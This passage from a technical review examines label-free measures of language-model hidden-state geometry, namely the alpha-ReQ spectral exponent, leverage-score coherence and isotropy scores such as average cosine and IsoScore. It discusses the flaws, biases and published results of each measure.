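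Intermediate layers mostly had exponents below 1 in the VGG networks and ResNets, and above 1 in the vision transformers. The deepest layers of all nine models had exponents close to 1, and accuracy rose with depth. On STL10, the correlation between exponent and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.922, both among layers with exponents above 1 and among layers with exponents below 1. The correlation was weaker for the earliest layers.

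Depth alone could produce this correlation. ImageNet training teaches a network to recognise objects, so its later layers should do this better whatever their spectra look like. If the exponent also approaches 1 with depth, its closeness to 1 will correlate with object recognition performance even if neither affects the other.

Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by comparing training runs. They trained ResNet-50 networks with Barlow Twins, a label-free method that penalises correlations between coordinates, and varied the penalty strength, projector width and learning rate. The exponent tracked test accuracy across these settings on CIFAR10 and STL10, but the training loss did not distinguish the better runs. Computing the exponent on ImageNet took about 4 minutes, while training a linear classifier took 58.

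However, their procedure for choosing a model still needs some labelled tests, though fewer than testing every run would. It keeps the runs whose exponents fall within a range, tests those runs with a linear classifier, and uses the accuracies to narrow the range for the next batch.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a good exponent as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. It is not sufficient because shuffling the vectors among the images would leave the covariance matrix, and therefore the exponent, unchanged, even though a vector would no longer have anything to do with its image's label. "Necessary" is too strong, because an invertible linear map can give the vectors almost any exponent without changing which linear classifiers are possible.

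The exponent can also come from the data. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) studied Gaussian data with a power-law exponent above 1. They proved that an untrained layer, made of a random linear projection followed by a polynomial nonlinearity, preserves this exponent up to a logarithmic correction. It therefore makes sense to measure the exponent on the same text in an untrained copy of a language model before attributing the trained model's exponent to training.

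### Why the fit is fragile

When eigenvalues are plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, most of the points crowd at the right. With 1,000 eigenvalues, ranks 101 to 1,000 are 90% of the points but cover only a third of the horizontal axis. An ordinary least-squares fit weights each point equally, so the small eigenvalues largely determine the slope.

Suppose a spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues falls as $1/k$ up to rank 100 and as $1/k^2$ after that. Fitting a line on log-log axes gives an exponent of 1 for the first 100 eigenvalues, 2 for the other 900, and about 1.7 for all of them together. The combined exponent describes neither part of the spectrum, even though its fit has an $R^2$ of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit).

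One enormous eigenvalue, by contrast, barely affects the fitted exponent. An artificial spectrum of 1,024 eigenvalues that fall as $1/k$ can imitate the states after layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B if the first eigenvalue is enlarged until it holds 99.5% of the total. This change lowers the eigenvalue version of effective rank to 1.06, as in the real model, but raises the fitted exponent only from 1.00 to 1.04. Judged by the exponent alone, a layer with this spectrum would seem close to ideal.

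It is doubtful that language models have power-law spectra. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared five families of curves on language-model spectra, although the spectra came from a matrix used in information geometry, not a hidden-state covariance. A single power law was the best choice for under 7% of the combinations of model and context. Every combination had a break between the leading eigenvalues and the tail, where the median exponent was 1.73. The paper's power-law results therefore apply only to ranks 2 to 80, where the fit was very good ($R^2 = 0.99$).

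Statisticians have long objected to estimating exponents by fitting lines on logarithmic axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 10,000 numbers from a power-law distribution with an exponent of 2.5. Lines fitted to histograms gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5. Lines fitted to plots of the ranked values were much closer, giving 2.57 for whole numbers and 2.49 for continuous ones. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also found that common graphical methods give biased exponents.

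Alpha-ReQ uses ranked values, so it avoids the worst of this bias, but two of the other objections still apply. Neighbouring points in a ranked plot are strongly correlated, so the usual standard error is far too small. A high $R^2$ is also weak evidence for a power law, because other distributions can produce nearly straight lines over a wide range.

Clauset and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed numbers most probable. Their method assumes independent draws, but the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, so it does not transfer directly to hidden states. The rest of their advice still applies, which is to choose the range from the data, test whether a power law is plausible, and compare it with other curves.

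The fit is least reliable when the representation has collapsed. Suppose that 100 eigenvalues follow $1/k$ and the other 900 are zero apart from rounding error. If rounding leaves them at a billionth of the largest eigenvalue, the fitted exponent is about 4.1, and if it leaves them at a trillionth, the exponent is about 5.7. The exponent still indicates that something is wrong, but its exact value depends on numerical precision rather than on the representation.

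Garrido and colleagues also object that the power-law assumption fails for collapsed representations. They tested the consequences by comparing the runs that alpha-ReQ and RankMe chose in nine searches for training settings. Average accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point in five searches. In the other four, alpha-ReQ's choice was worse by 2.6 to 5.3 points.

One of those four losses, in a search over weight decay for SimCLR, came almost entirely from one dataset. The run chosen using alpha-ReQ scored 32.3% on ImageNet, against 68.3% for the run chosen using RankMe, but the two were about equally accurate on most other datasets. The comparison comes from the group that proposed RankMe, but it suggests that alpha-ReQ often works well enough and occasionally leads to a much worse choice.

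### Coherence: whether one row owns a direction

Coherence starts from the matrix $U$ in the singular value decomposition, keeping only the columns that belong to non-zero singular values. Each row of $U$ corresponds to one token or text. The squared length of row $U_i$ is its leverage score, which lies between 0 and 1. The scores of all the rows add up to the rank $r$. For a matrix with $n$ rows, the row-side coherence is

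$$\mu_{\text{row}} = \frac{n}{r}\,\max_i \lVert U_i \rVert^2$$

A matrix with 1,000 rows and rank 10 has an average leverage score of 0.01. If every row has this score, the coherence is 100 × 0.01 = 1, its minimum. If one row is the only one with a component along some direction, its leverage score is 1 and the coherence is 100, the maximum.

The column-side version applies the same formula to $V$ and measures whether the directions are concentrated in a few coordinates. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) proposed coherence as a label-free quality score and defines it as the larger of the row-side and column-side values.

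The coherence formula does not include the singular values, so a row can raise coherence without contributing much variance. A start token with an enormous norm has a leverage score close to 1. A token of ordinary norm has the same score if it has even a tiny component in a direction where no other token has any, so coherence cannot distinguish the two cases.

The four-token toy matrix from the start illustrates the reverse. After centring, its rows are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two rows are twice as long as the others, yet every row has a leverage score of 0.5 and the coherence is 1. Without centring, the coherence is 1.49, so coherence values also need to be reported with a note on whether the matrix was centred.

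"Coherence" has several other meanings in nearby research. In compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements, mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns of a matrix. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses "incoherence" for the average cosine between position vectors and context vectors, which was about 0.05 in GPT-2. Coherence can also have its everyday meaning, that the parts of a text connect logically. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compares hidden states to detect texts with shuffled sentences, which token counts cannot reveal.

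### Why coherence is empty for short prompts

The row-side coherence is always 1, and therefore uninformative, when a full-rank matrix has no more rows than columns. In that case $r = n$, so $U$ is a square orthogonal matrix and each of its rows has length 1. Every leverage score is therefore 1, and the coherence is $(n/n) \times 1 = 1$.

This applies to a 200-token prompt in any model with at least 200 coordinates, provided that the rows are linearly independent. The coherence would be 1 even if the first token's row were ten thousand times as long as the others. Centring doesn't help, because it normally lowers the rank to $n-1$ and every leverage score to $1 - 1/n$, which leaves the coherence at exactly 1.

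Longer inputs raise the maximum row-side coherence only gradually. For a full-rank matrix with 1,024 columns, the maximum is 2 with 2,048 rows. For Wang's pooled matrix, which has about 31,000 rows, it is about 30. Using only the leading few columns of $U$ would make the measure informative for short prompts, but the result would then depend on how many columns are kept.

For a short prompt, column-side coherence can still vary. With 40 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, it can reach about 102 if a direction lies entirely along one coordinate, so it may indicate massive activations. However, it depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating all the hidden states together can change it, while effective rank and alpha-ReQ stay the same.

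Few published studies apply coherence to the hidden states of language models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses a measure close to the column-side version. It takes the first token's hidden state across the layers of GPT-2 and Llama models and divides the largest coordinate by the vector's norm. The ratio is 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and about 0.03 if 1,024 coordinates contribute equally.

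Leverage scores can be used to compress the keys and values stored for attention. A language model stores these vectors for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but they take up a lot of memory in long contexts. *Compactor* (2025) chooses which tokens to keep partly by their approximate leverage scores, and *Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition* (2025) also ranks tokens by leverage. Each attention head typically has only 64 or 128 coordinates, so in a long context its key and value matrices have many more rows than columns, and the scores can differ between tokens.

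*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) measures "key incoherence", which uses the squared lengths of the key vectors in place of leverage scores and divides the largest by the average. Across 5,888 heads in 16 language models, the mean was 1.5, so no single token's key vector was much longer than the rest. Randomly initialised models also gave about 1.5. Lee attributes this to layer normalisation, which equalises the lengths of the vectors before the model computes the keys.

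This simpler formula also works for short prompts. If one of 200 raw hidden states were 100 times as long as each of the others, the formula would give 196, while row-side coherence would remain at 1. Comparing lengths directly is an easier and more informative way to find a dominant token.

Lee also examined singular vectors, but of attention-score matrices. Lee measured each vector's concentration by summing the fourth powers of its entries and multiplying by the number of entries, which gives 1 for a perfectly even vector and about 3 for a random Gaussian one. All 400 measurements were between 2.85 and 3.63, so the singular vectors were about as spread out as random ones. Lee's proof that this quantity tends to zero for long texts contains an error, since the quantity can never be below 1, but the measurements do not depend on the proof.

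### How coherence performed in tests

Tsitsulin and colleagues wanted to know how easily a linear classifier could fit a representation. The classifier's squared error depends on how well the columns of $U$ match those of the target matrix, which has one row per image and a 1 in the column for that image's class. They argue that higher coherence makes a good match more likely.

The argument fails for classes of equal size. With 1,000 images in ten classes of 100, every row of the target matrix has a leverage score of 1/100, so the matrix has a row-side coherence of 1, the lowest possible value. A rank-10 representation that matched the target perfectly would have the same coherence. Support for coherence as a quality score therefore has to come from experiments.

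Tsitsulin and colleagues first computed each measure on ImageNet's training images for more than 30 image models from a public collection, most of them trained with labels, and compared the results with the models' ImageNet accuracy. Coherence, alpha-ReQ, NESum (which is closely related to stable rank) and the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) all correlated significantly with accuracy. Alpha-ReQ had notable outliers, which they thought might come from problems fitting the power law.

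They then used the validation images for over 1,000 models, and most of the correlations fell to nearly zero. Only the correlations for NESum, stable rank and SelfCluster, a measure of how tightly the vectors cluster compared with random ones, remained significant. RankMe did not predict accuracy in either test, though Garrido and colleagues had warned against using it on models trained in different ways, as these were.

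Tsitsulin and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the drop, but their experiment cannot separate them. The larger collection included many weak models, whereas the smaller one contained only models among the best for their size or speed. The validation set also has far fewer images.

They tested the effect of sample size by computing each measure on batches of 128 to 65,536 training images. The table gives the batch size needed to come within a given fraction of the value for the full training set. A dash means none of the batch sizes tested was large enough.

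| Measure | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-ReQ | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 | – |
| NESum | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| RankMe | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Stable rank | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Condition number | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Coherence | – | – | – | – |

Coherence was the least stable measure by a wide margin. It depends on the single most extreme row, which a sample will probably miss. The sample size also limits how high it can go. For full-rank vectors of 2,048 numbers, row-side coherence can be at most 32 in a batch of 65,536 images, but up to 625 in the full training set of about 1.28 million. If the true value is above 64, every batch in the table will give less than half of it.

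The paper also misprints the formula for stable rank by taking the square root of its numerator, the sum of the squared singular values. This gives 0.10 instead of 1.03 for the earlier example of 10, 1, 1 and 1, although stable rank can never be below 1. The misprint probably did not affect the results, because the printed formula would give smaller values as the number of images grew, while the values in the table stay steady.

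Coherence did far better on graphs. Tsitsulin and colleagues ran DeepWalk, which assigns a vector to each node of a graph, on nine datasets. They deleted more and more edges, either at random or in a way that kept the graph connected, and measured how well the vectors predicted each node's category. The average rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.95 with random deletion and 0.99 when the graph stayed connected. The corresponding averages were 0.45 and −0.47 for RankMe, and −0.50 and 0.48 for alpha-ReQ.

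These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because only the number of edges varied within each graph. Any measure that rises steadily with the number of edges will correlate almost perfectly with accuracy if accuracy rises too, whatever the reason. Coherence's correlation kept the same sign under both kinds of deletion, which is a real advantage, but choosing among models trained in different ways is a harder test.

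Jeong and Donnat (2025), in *LOBSTUR*, used several label-free measures to choose among graph neural networks with different training methods and settings. On six classification datasets, the networks chosen by coherence had an average accuracy of 0.59, the lowest of any measure they compared. The networks chosen by alpha-ReQ averaged 0.67, those chosen by RankMe 0.66, and those chosen by stable rank 0.68. On four regression datasets, coherence did better than alpha-ReQ, with an average score of 0.32 against 0.24.

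The two groups also disagree about what high coherence means. Tsitsulin and colleagues treat it as a good sign, while Jeong and Donnat warn that it can indicate poorly distributed singular vectors, with a few rows holding most of the weight. For language models, the second interpretation seems safer, since an extreme row may just be the start token. Given this disagreement, coherence is better suited to finding unusual rows than to scoring quality.

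*Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, from December 2025, tested both measures against one called Persistence. To compute it, imagine a ball growing around every vector. As the balls meet, separate clusters merge, and loops form and then fill in. Persistence adds up how long these clusters and loops last, then divides by the largest distance between any two vectors. The table shows the strength of each measure's rank correlation with performance on later tasks:

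| Measure | Banking data | Shopping behaviour | Film recommendations | Choosing when to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| RankMe | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Alpha-ReQ | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Alpha-ReQ and coherence did poorly throughout, but none of the models was a transformer language model. The test may also be unfair to alpha-ReQ, because a rank correlation is strong only if performance keeps rising or keeps falling as the exponent grows. Agrawal and colleagues predict that performance peaks when the exponent is near 1, so the correlation could be close to zero even if they were exactly right. Correlating performance with the exponent's distance from 1 would be a better test.

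## Isotropy: whether hidden states point in all directions equally

Hidden states are isotropic if they spread equally in all directions, but researchers measure this either from the origin or from the mean of the hidden states. Measured from the origin, a cloud of hidden states is anisotropic if most of its vectors point in a similar direction, which happens whenever the whole cloud is far from zero. Measured from the mean, it is anisotropic if it varies more along some directions than others. A cloud can be anisotropic in one sense but not the other, and much of the disagreement about isotropy in language models comes from conflating the two.

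### Four measures

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) averages the cosine similarity between the hidden states of random pairs of words from different contexts. By this measure, hidden states are isotropic if the average is near 0 and anisotropic if it is near 1.

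For vectors drawn independently, the expected value has an exact form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\Big] \Big\rVert^2$$

Average cosine is the squared length of the mean vector after every vector is rescaled to length 1. It therefore measures only how strongly the vectors share one direction.

The partition-function score, which Mu and Viswanath proposed for word vectors, uses the sum

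$$Z(c) = \sum_x \exp(c^\top x)$$

where $c$ is a vector of length 1. The score is the smallest value of $Z$ over all directions divided by the largest, so it is 1 if every direction gives the same sum. Nobody can check infinitely many directions, so in practice researchers try only the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The score depends on scale. For a centred Gaussian cloud with variances between 1 and 3, it is about 0.37, and doubling the length of every vector lowers it to 0.02. The eigenvector shortcut adds another problem. When Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, rotated one cloud by 120 degrees, the score went from 0.445 to 0.673. A likely reason is that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, while $Z(c)$ and $Z(-c)$ differ if the cloud is off-centre.

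The top direction's share of variance is the reciprocal of stable rank. Ethayarajh's formula for it uses the singular values of the uncentred matrix, so an offset shared by all the hidden states counts as variance.

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to ignore the mean. They centre the cloud, list its variances along the principal directions, rescale this list to a standard length, and measure its distance from a list of ones. They then convert the distance to a scale from 0 (all the variance along one direction) to 1 (equal variance along every direction). The published formula has several steps, but for $n$ coordinates it simplifies to

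$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{n - 1}$$

For a model of a given width, IsoScore contains the same information as the participation ratio of the centred matrix and has the same bias in small samples. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) sampled from a 768-dimensional distribution with a true IsoScore of 0.86 and found that the estimated score was much too low unless the rows far outnumbered the columns. The approximation from Chun and colleagues gives a score of about 0.44 for 700 rows. Rudman and Eickhoff correct the bias by averaging the small sample's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample.

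### One cloud, four answers

Suppose that hidden states have 768 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the variance is the same in every direction. Now add 50 to one coordinate of every vector. The squared length of a typical vector rises from 768 to 3,268, and 2,500 of that comes from the shared offset. The average cosine between vectors therefore rises from 0 to 2,500 / 3,268, or about 0.765, even though the covariance matrix hasn't changed.

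The table compares this shift with two other changes to the same cloud. One multiplies a single coordinate by 50 without moving its mean. The other sets that coordinate to 1,000 in one row in every hundred. All values are for a very large sample.

| Measure | Even cloud | Every row shifted by 50 | One coordinate multiplied by 50 | One row in 100 set to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.765 | 0 | 0.0001 |
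| Partition-function score | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Top direction's share, uncentred | 0.1% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 93% |
| Top direction's share, centred | 0.1% | 0.1% | 76.5% | 93% |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

Of the three altered clouds, only the shifted one has a high average cosine, and it is also the only one that is perfectly isotropic by IsoScore. The partition-function score is low for all three, so a low score cannot be used to tell which alteration is present.

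A few very long rows can push IsoScore almost to zero, as in the last column, so it is not a safe replacement for average cosine. Average cosine barely changes there because it scales every vector to the same length before comparing them. Massive activations often produce such rows in real hidden states. After layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, where one direction holds 99.5% of the variance, IsoScore would be about 0.00001 regardless of how the ordinary tokens' vectors are distributed.

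Rudman and colleagues ran six tests on IsoScore and four other measures, such as whether a score stays the same when the mean changes. Only IsoScore passed all six. But they derived the tests from the definition of isotropy as equal variance, so a measure of shared direction was bound to fail. Shared direction still matters to anyone who compares hidden states by cosine similarity, as many search systems do.

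### Isotropy by layer

Ethayarajh tested BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions; GPT-2, a decoder-only transformer; and ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers. The input sentences came from similarity tasks in which the same words appear in different contexts. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until the words had almost the same direction in layer 12. Cosines generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which does not use context, was close to isotropic.

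Researchers usually describe this result by saying that hidden states occupy a "narrow cone". Ethayarajh drew the more practical conclusion that a cosine means little without a baseline. If random words in a layer have an average cosine of 0.99, then two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair, even though 0.95 looks high. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average before interpreting any similarity.

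Rudman and colleagues measured the IsoScore of every layer in GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on WikiText-2. All the scores were below 0.18, but later layers did not score clearly lower than early ones. The rise in average cosine with depth therefore seems to come more from a growing offset than from a loss of spread. GPT-2's offset was large, with entries of the mean vector ranging from −32 to 198.

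They also concluded that GPT and GPT-2 do not use even one dimension uniformly. This is impossible under their own formula, which counts dimensions by the participation ratio, and that ratio is never below 1. At the other end of the range, an IsoScore of 0.18 in a model with 768 coordinates corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139, and most people would not describe that as a narrow cone.

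### A few coordinates account for most of the cosine

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* with 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the average cosine. The table shows some of the most anisotropic layers.

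| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, and XLNet is another transformer from the same period. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. This closely resembles the shifted cloud in the toy example. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer, it was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

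Rudman and colleagues found much lower average cosines than Ethayarajh had. Differences in text or processing explain this better than sampling noise, which they thought was the likely reason because earlier studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.03, and Timkey and van Schijndel obtained an average of 0.885 for GPT-2's last layer even with 500,000 pairs.

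A large constant coordinate would be fairly harmless. It would raise all cosines together, but mostly preserve which pairs were more similar than others. To find out whether this was the case, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributor and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The $R^2$ was 0.82 in GPT-2's last layer, but 0.05 in BERT's layer 11 and 0.03 in XLNet's last layer. In those two layers, a single coordinate almost completely determined which tokens looked similar. (The published results for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, which looks like a copying error, so the single-coordinate results are the ones to rely on.)

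The outlier coordinates tended to respond to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between tokens in first position was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere.

A coordinate can dominate the cosine but have little effect on the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT. One likely reason for the mismatch is that later computations multiply each coordinate by learned weights, which can shrink a large coordinate, whereas cosine similarity uses the raw values.

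They recommend standardising the hidden states by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They tested this on 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human similarity ratings, representing each word by the average of its hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in nearly every layer except the early layers of BERT. It also removed most of the apparent decline in agreement in the last layers, which then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates also vary a lot.

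Standardising gives each coordinate the same variance but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. It can therefore make cosines useful again without bringing IsoScore to 1.

### Isotropy within clusters

Hidden states may also fall into separate clusters. If they do, a single measurement over all of them mostly describes how the clusters are arranged. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the hidden states of models such as BERT. They argued that the hidden states are isotropic within the clusters, which would explain how models with such similar vectors can work so well.

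Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, tested the idea by grouping hidden states with k-means, a standard clustering method, and centring each cluster separately. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had found. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the two results differ because Cai and colleagues measured isotropy with cosine similarity. This is plausible, because centring a cluster removes its shared offset, which brings the average cosine within it close to zero even if its points lie nearly along a line. Showing that the points spread equally in all directions requires a measure of variance.

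### Whether anisotropy is built into transformers

The older explanation attributes anisotropy to rare words. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others, which pushes their output vectors away from the current hidden state. A rare token almost never comes next, so its vector is pushed repeatedly, and if the hidden states share a direction, the pushes all point the same way. Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so the drift reaches the hidden states too. The view had broadened by 2023, when *The Shape of Learning* described anisotropy as common to all transformer-based architectures.

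If rare words were the only cause, models without a word vocabulary should be much less anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that take characters or bytes as input. All of them had high average cosines in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to be the most anisotropic. In three speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Image transformers varied more, and one, MiT, was close to isotropic. Most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, were isotropic, although ResNet-50 was not.

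Godey and colleagues also report that anisotropy in some models does not come from a drift in a shared direction, because a layer's average cosine did not correlate with the length of its mean vector. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a high average cosine always means, by definition, that the vectors share a direction. The length of the mean vector also depends on the length of the hidden states, which changes from layer to layer. Dividing the mean vector's length by the typical hidden-state length in each layer would have been a fairer test.

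Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself causes anisotropy. Attention scores are dot products between one token's query vector and another's key vector, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights. Sharp attention, with most of the weight on a few tokens, requires large differences between scores. When they added a shared offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, attention became sharper, though only slightly when the offset was small. They then followed one BERT model through training and found that, as attention grew sharper, the average query and the average key came to lie along the same line, pointing in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones.

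However, the alignment itself cannot sharpen attention. If all keys share an offset, its dot product with a given query is the same for every key, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. An offset shared by all queries can have an effect, because it favours the same keys whichever token is attending. A drift in the queries could therefore help produce attention sinks, but the matching drift in the keys needs another explanation. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), suggested that a revised attention operation might allow sharp attention without distorting the hidden states. Trying such an operation would be a more direct test.

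Machina and Mercer (2024) replied with counterexamples in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reporting that the larger models in Pythia, an openly released family of decoder-only transformers, have isotropic embedding spaces. A single isotropic transformer is enough to show that the architecture does not require anisotropy, and MiT arguably already was one. Anisotropy also occurs in language models that are not transformers, such as ELMo. Ordinary training still seems to make it likely in transformers.

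Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) returned to word frequency in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, following input embeddings through the later checkpoints of several models. In Pythia and SmolLM2, another family of small decoder-only models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their own average positions than those of rare tokens did. The correlation between log frequency and average distance from these positions was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, it was −0.2 for the smaller model and +0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues describe EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, but the larger model's correlation is in the opposite direction.

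They offer a geometric explanation of how frequency could lead to anisotropy. They assume that token vectors lie near a curved surface, at least locally. A small patch of a curved surface looks flat, so vectors that stay within a small region carry little information about its curvature. Training then mostly strengthens the directions that lie along the flat patch. As evidence, they compared the main directions of the models' activations during training with an equal number of directions at right angles to the patch. The activation directions contained an unusually large share of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. If training keeps adding to directions that are already strong, a small initial unevenness could grow. The gradient result fits this account, but it does not show that frequency starts the process.

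### Whether more isotropy helps

The case for isotropy came from work on older word vectors such as Word2Vec, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Mu and Viswanath found that subtracting the mean and removing the leading directions improved these vectors on word and sentence similarity. Researchers supposed that language models also left most of their space unused, and developed several ways to make their hidden states more isotropic.

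Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, compared three of them:

- Cosine regularisation adds a penalty during training for high cosines between output vectors.
- Spectrum control adds a penalty that makes the singular values of the output matrix fall more slowly.
- A flow model learns an invertible map from the hidden states to an even Gaussian cloud.

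None of the methods tested for increasing isotropy gave consistent gains. On nine language-understanding tasks with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the adjusted models rarely did noticeably better than the originals, and some did worse. Spectrum control sometimes stopped a model from learning at all, so that it gave the same answer to every question. In translation, spectrum control raised a partition-type isotropy score from about 0.88 to 1.00, but quality fell from 26.2 to 22.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) for English to Romanian, and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Cosine regularisation had little effect on isotropy or quality. The flow model matched the originals but took 4 to 10 times as long to train.

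These translation results do not prove that isotropy itself is harmful. The scores describe the output matrix, not the hidden states, and changing the geometry of a trained matrix could hurt translation for other reasons.

Rudman and Eickhoff ran a more direct test by moving isotropy in both directions. Their method, I-STAR, fine-tunes a model with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

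where IsoScore* is the version corrected for small samples, computed on the hidden states of all layers together. A positive $\lambda$ encourages isotropy and a negative one discourages it. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on nine tasks with five random seeds each.

Models usually performed better when their hidden states were less isotropic. With a negative $\lambda$, I-STAR's average score was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, equal in one and lower in five. Most of the gains were under one percentage point. This count somewhat overstates I-STAR's advantage, because Rudman and Eickhoff tried 24 combinations of its two extra settings. The trend across values of $\lambda$ is better evidence. It was clearest for question answering, sentence similarity and a small inference task, and weak for ALBERT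 on two other tasks.

They also tested cosine regularisation on hidden states. It moved the mean, mainly along one coordinate, and left IsoScore* between 0.004 and 0.007, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6. Experiments reported to raise isotropy by lowering the average cosine may therefore have only removed an offset.

In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) give a possible reason why less isotropy helps. A linear classifier works best if the vectors of each class lie close together and far from other classes. They argue that isotropy requires all vectors to be far apart, including those in the same class, so the vectors cannot be both well clustered and isotropic.

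This is too strong as a general claim. Three tight clusters of equal size at the corners of an equilateral triangle are perfectly separated, yet the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so IsoScore is 1. The proof misses such cases because it drops the denominator of a cosine, as Mickus and colleagues acknowledge, and so equates spreading the vectors out with spreading them evenly.

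But isotropy conflicts with tight class clusters when there are few classes. If each of $K$ classes shrinks to a single point, the centred cloud spans at most $K-1$ dimensions, so IsoScore cannot exceed $(K-2)/(n-1)$. This limit is 0 for two classes and 0.0013 for three classes with 768 coordinates. Six of the nine tasks in the I-STAR experiments have two classes, which may explain part of the benefit of lower isotropy. The argument is much weaker for a model's original training, because predicting the next token means choosing among tens of thousands of classes.

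The experiments by Mickus and colleagues fit this narrower version. They trained sentence and word vectors, along with a linear classifier, to fit the labels. During training, the clusters became tighter and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98 in four tasks. As in the graph experiments with coherence, steady trends alone can produce correlations this strong, so their sign is more informative than their size.

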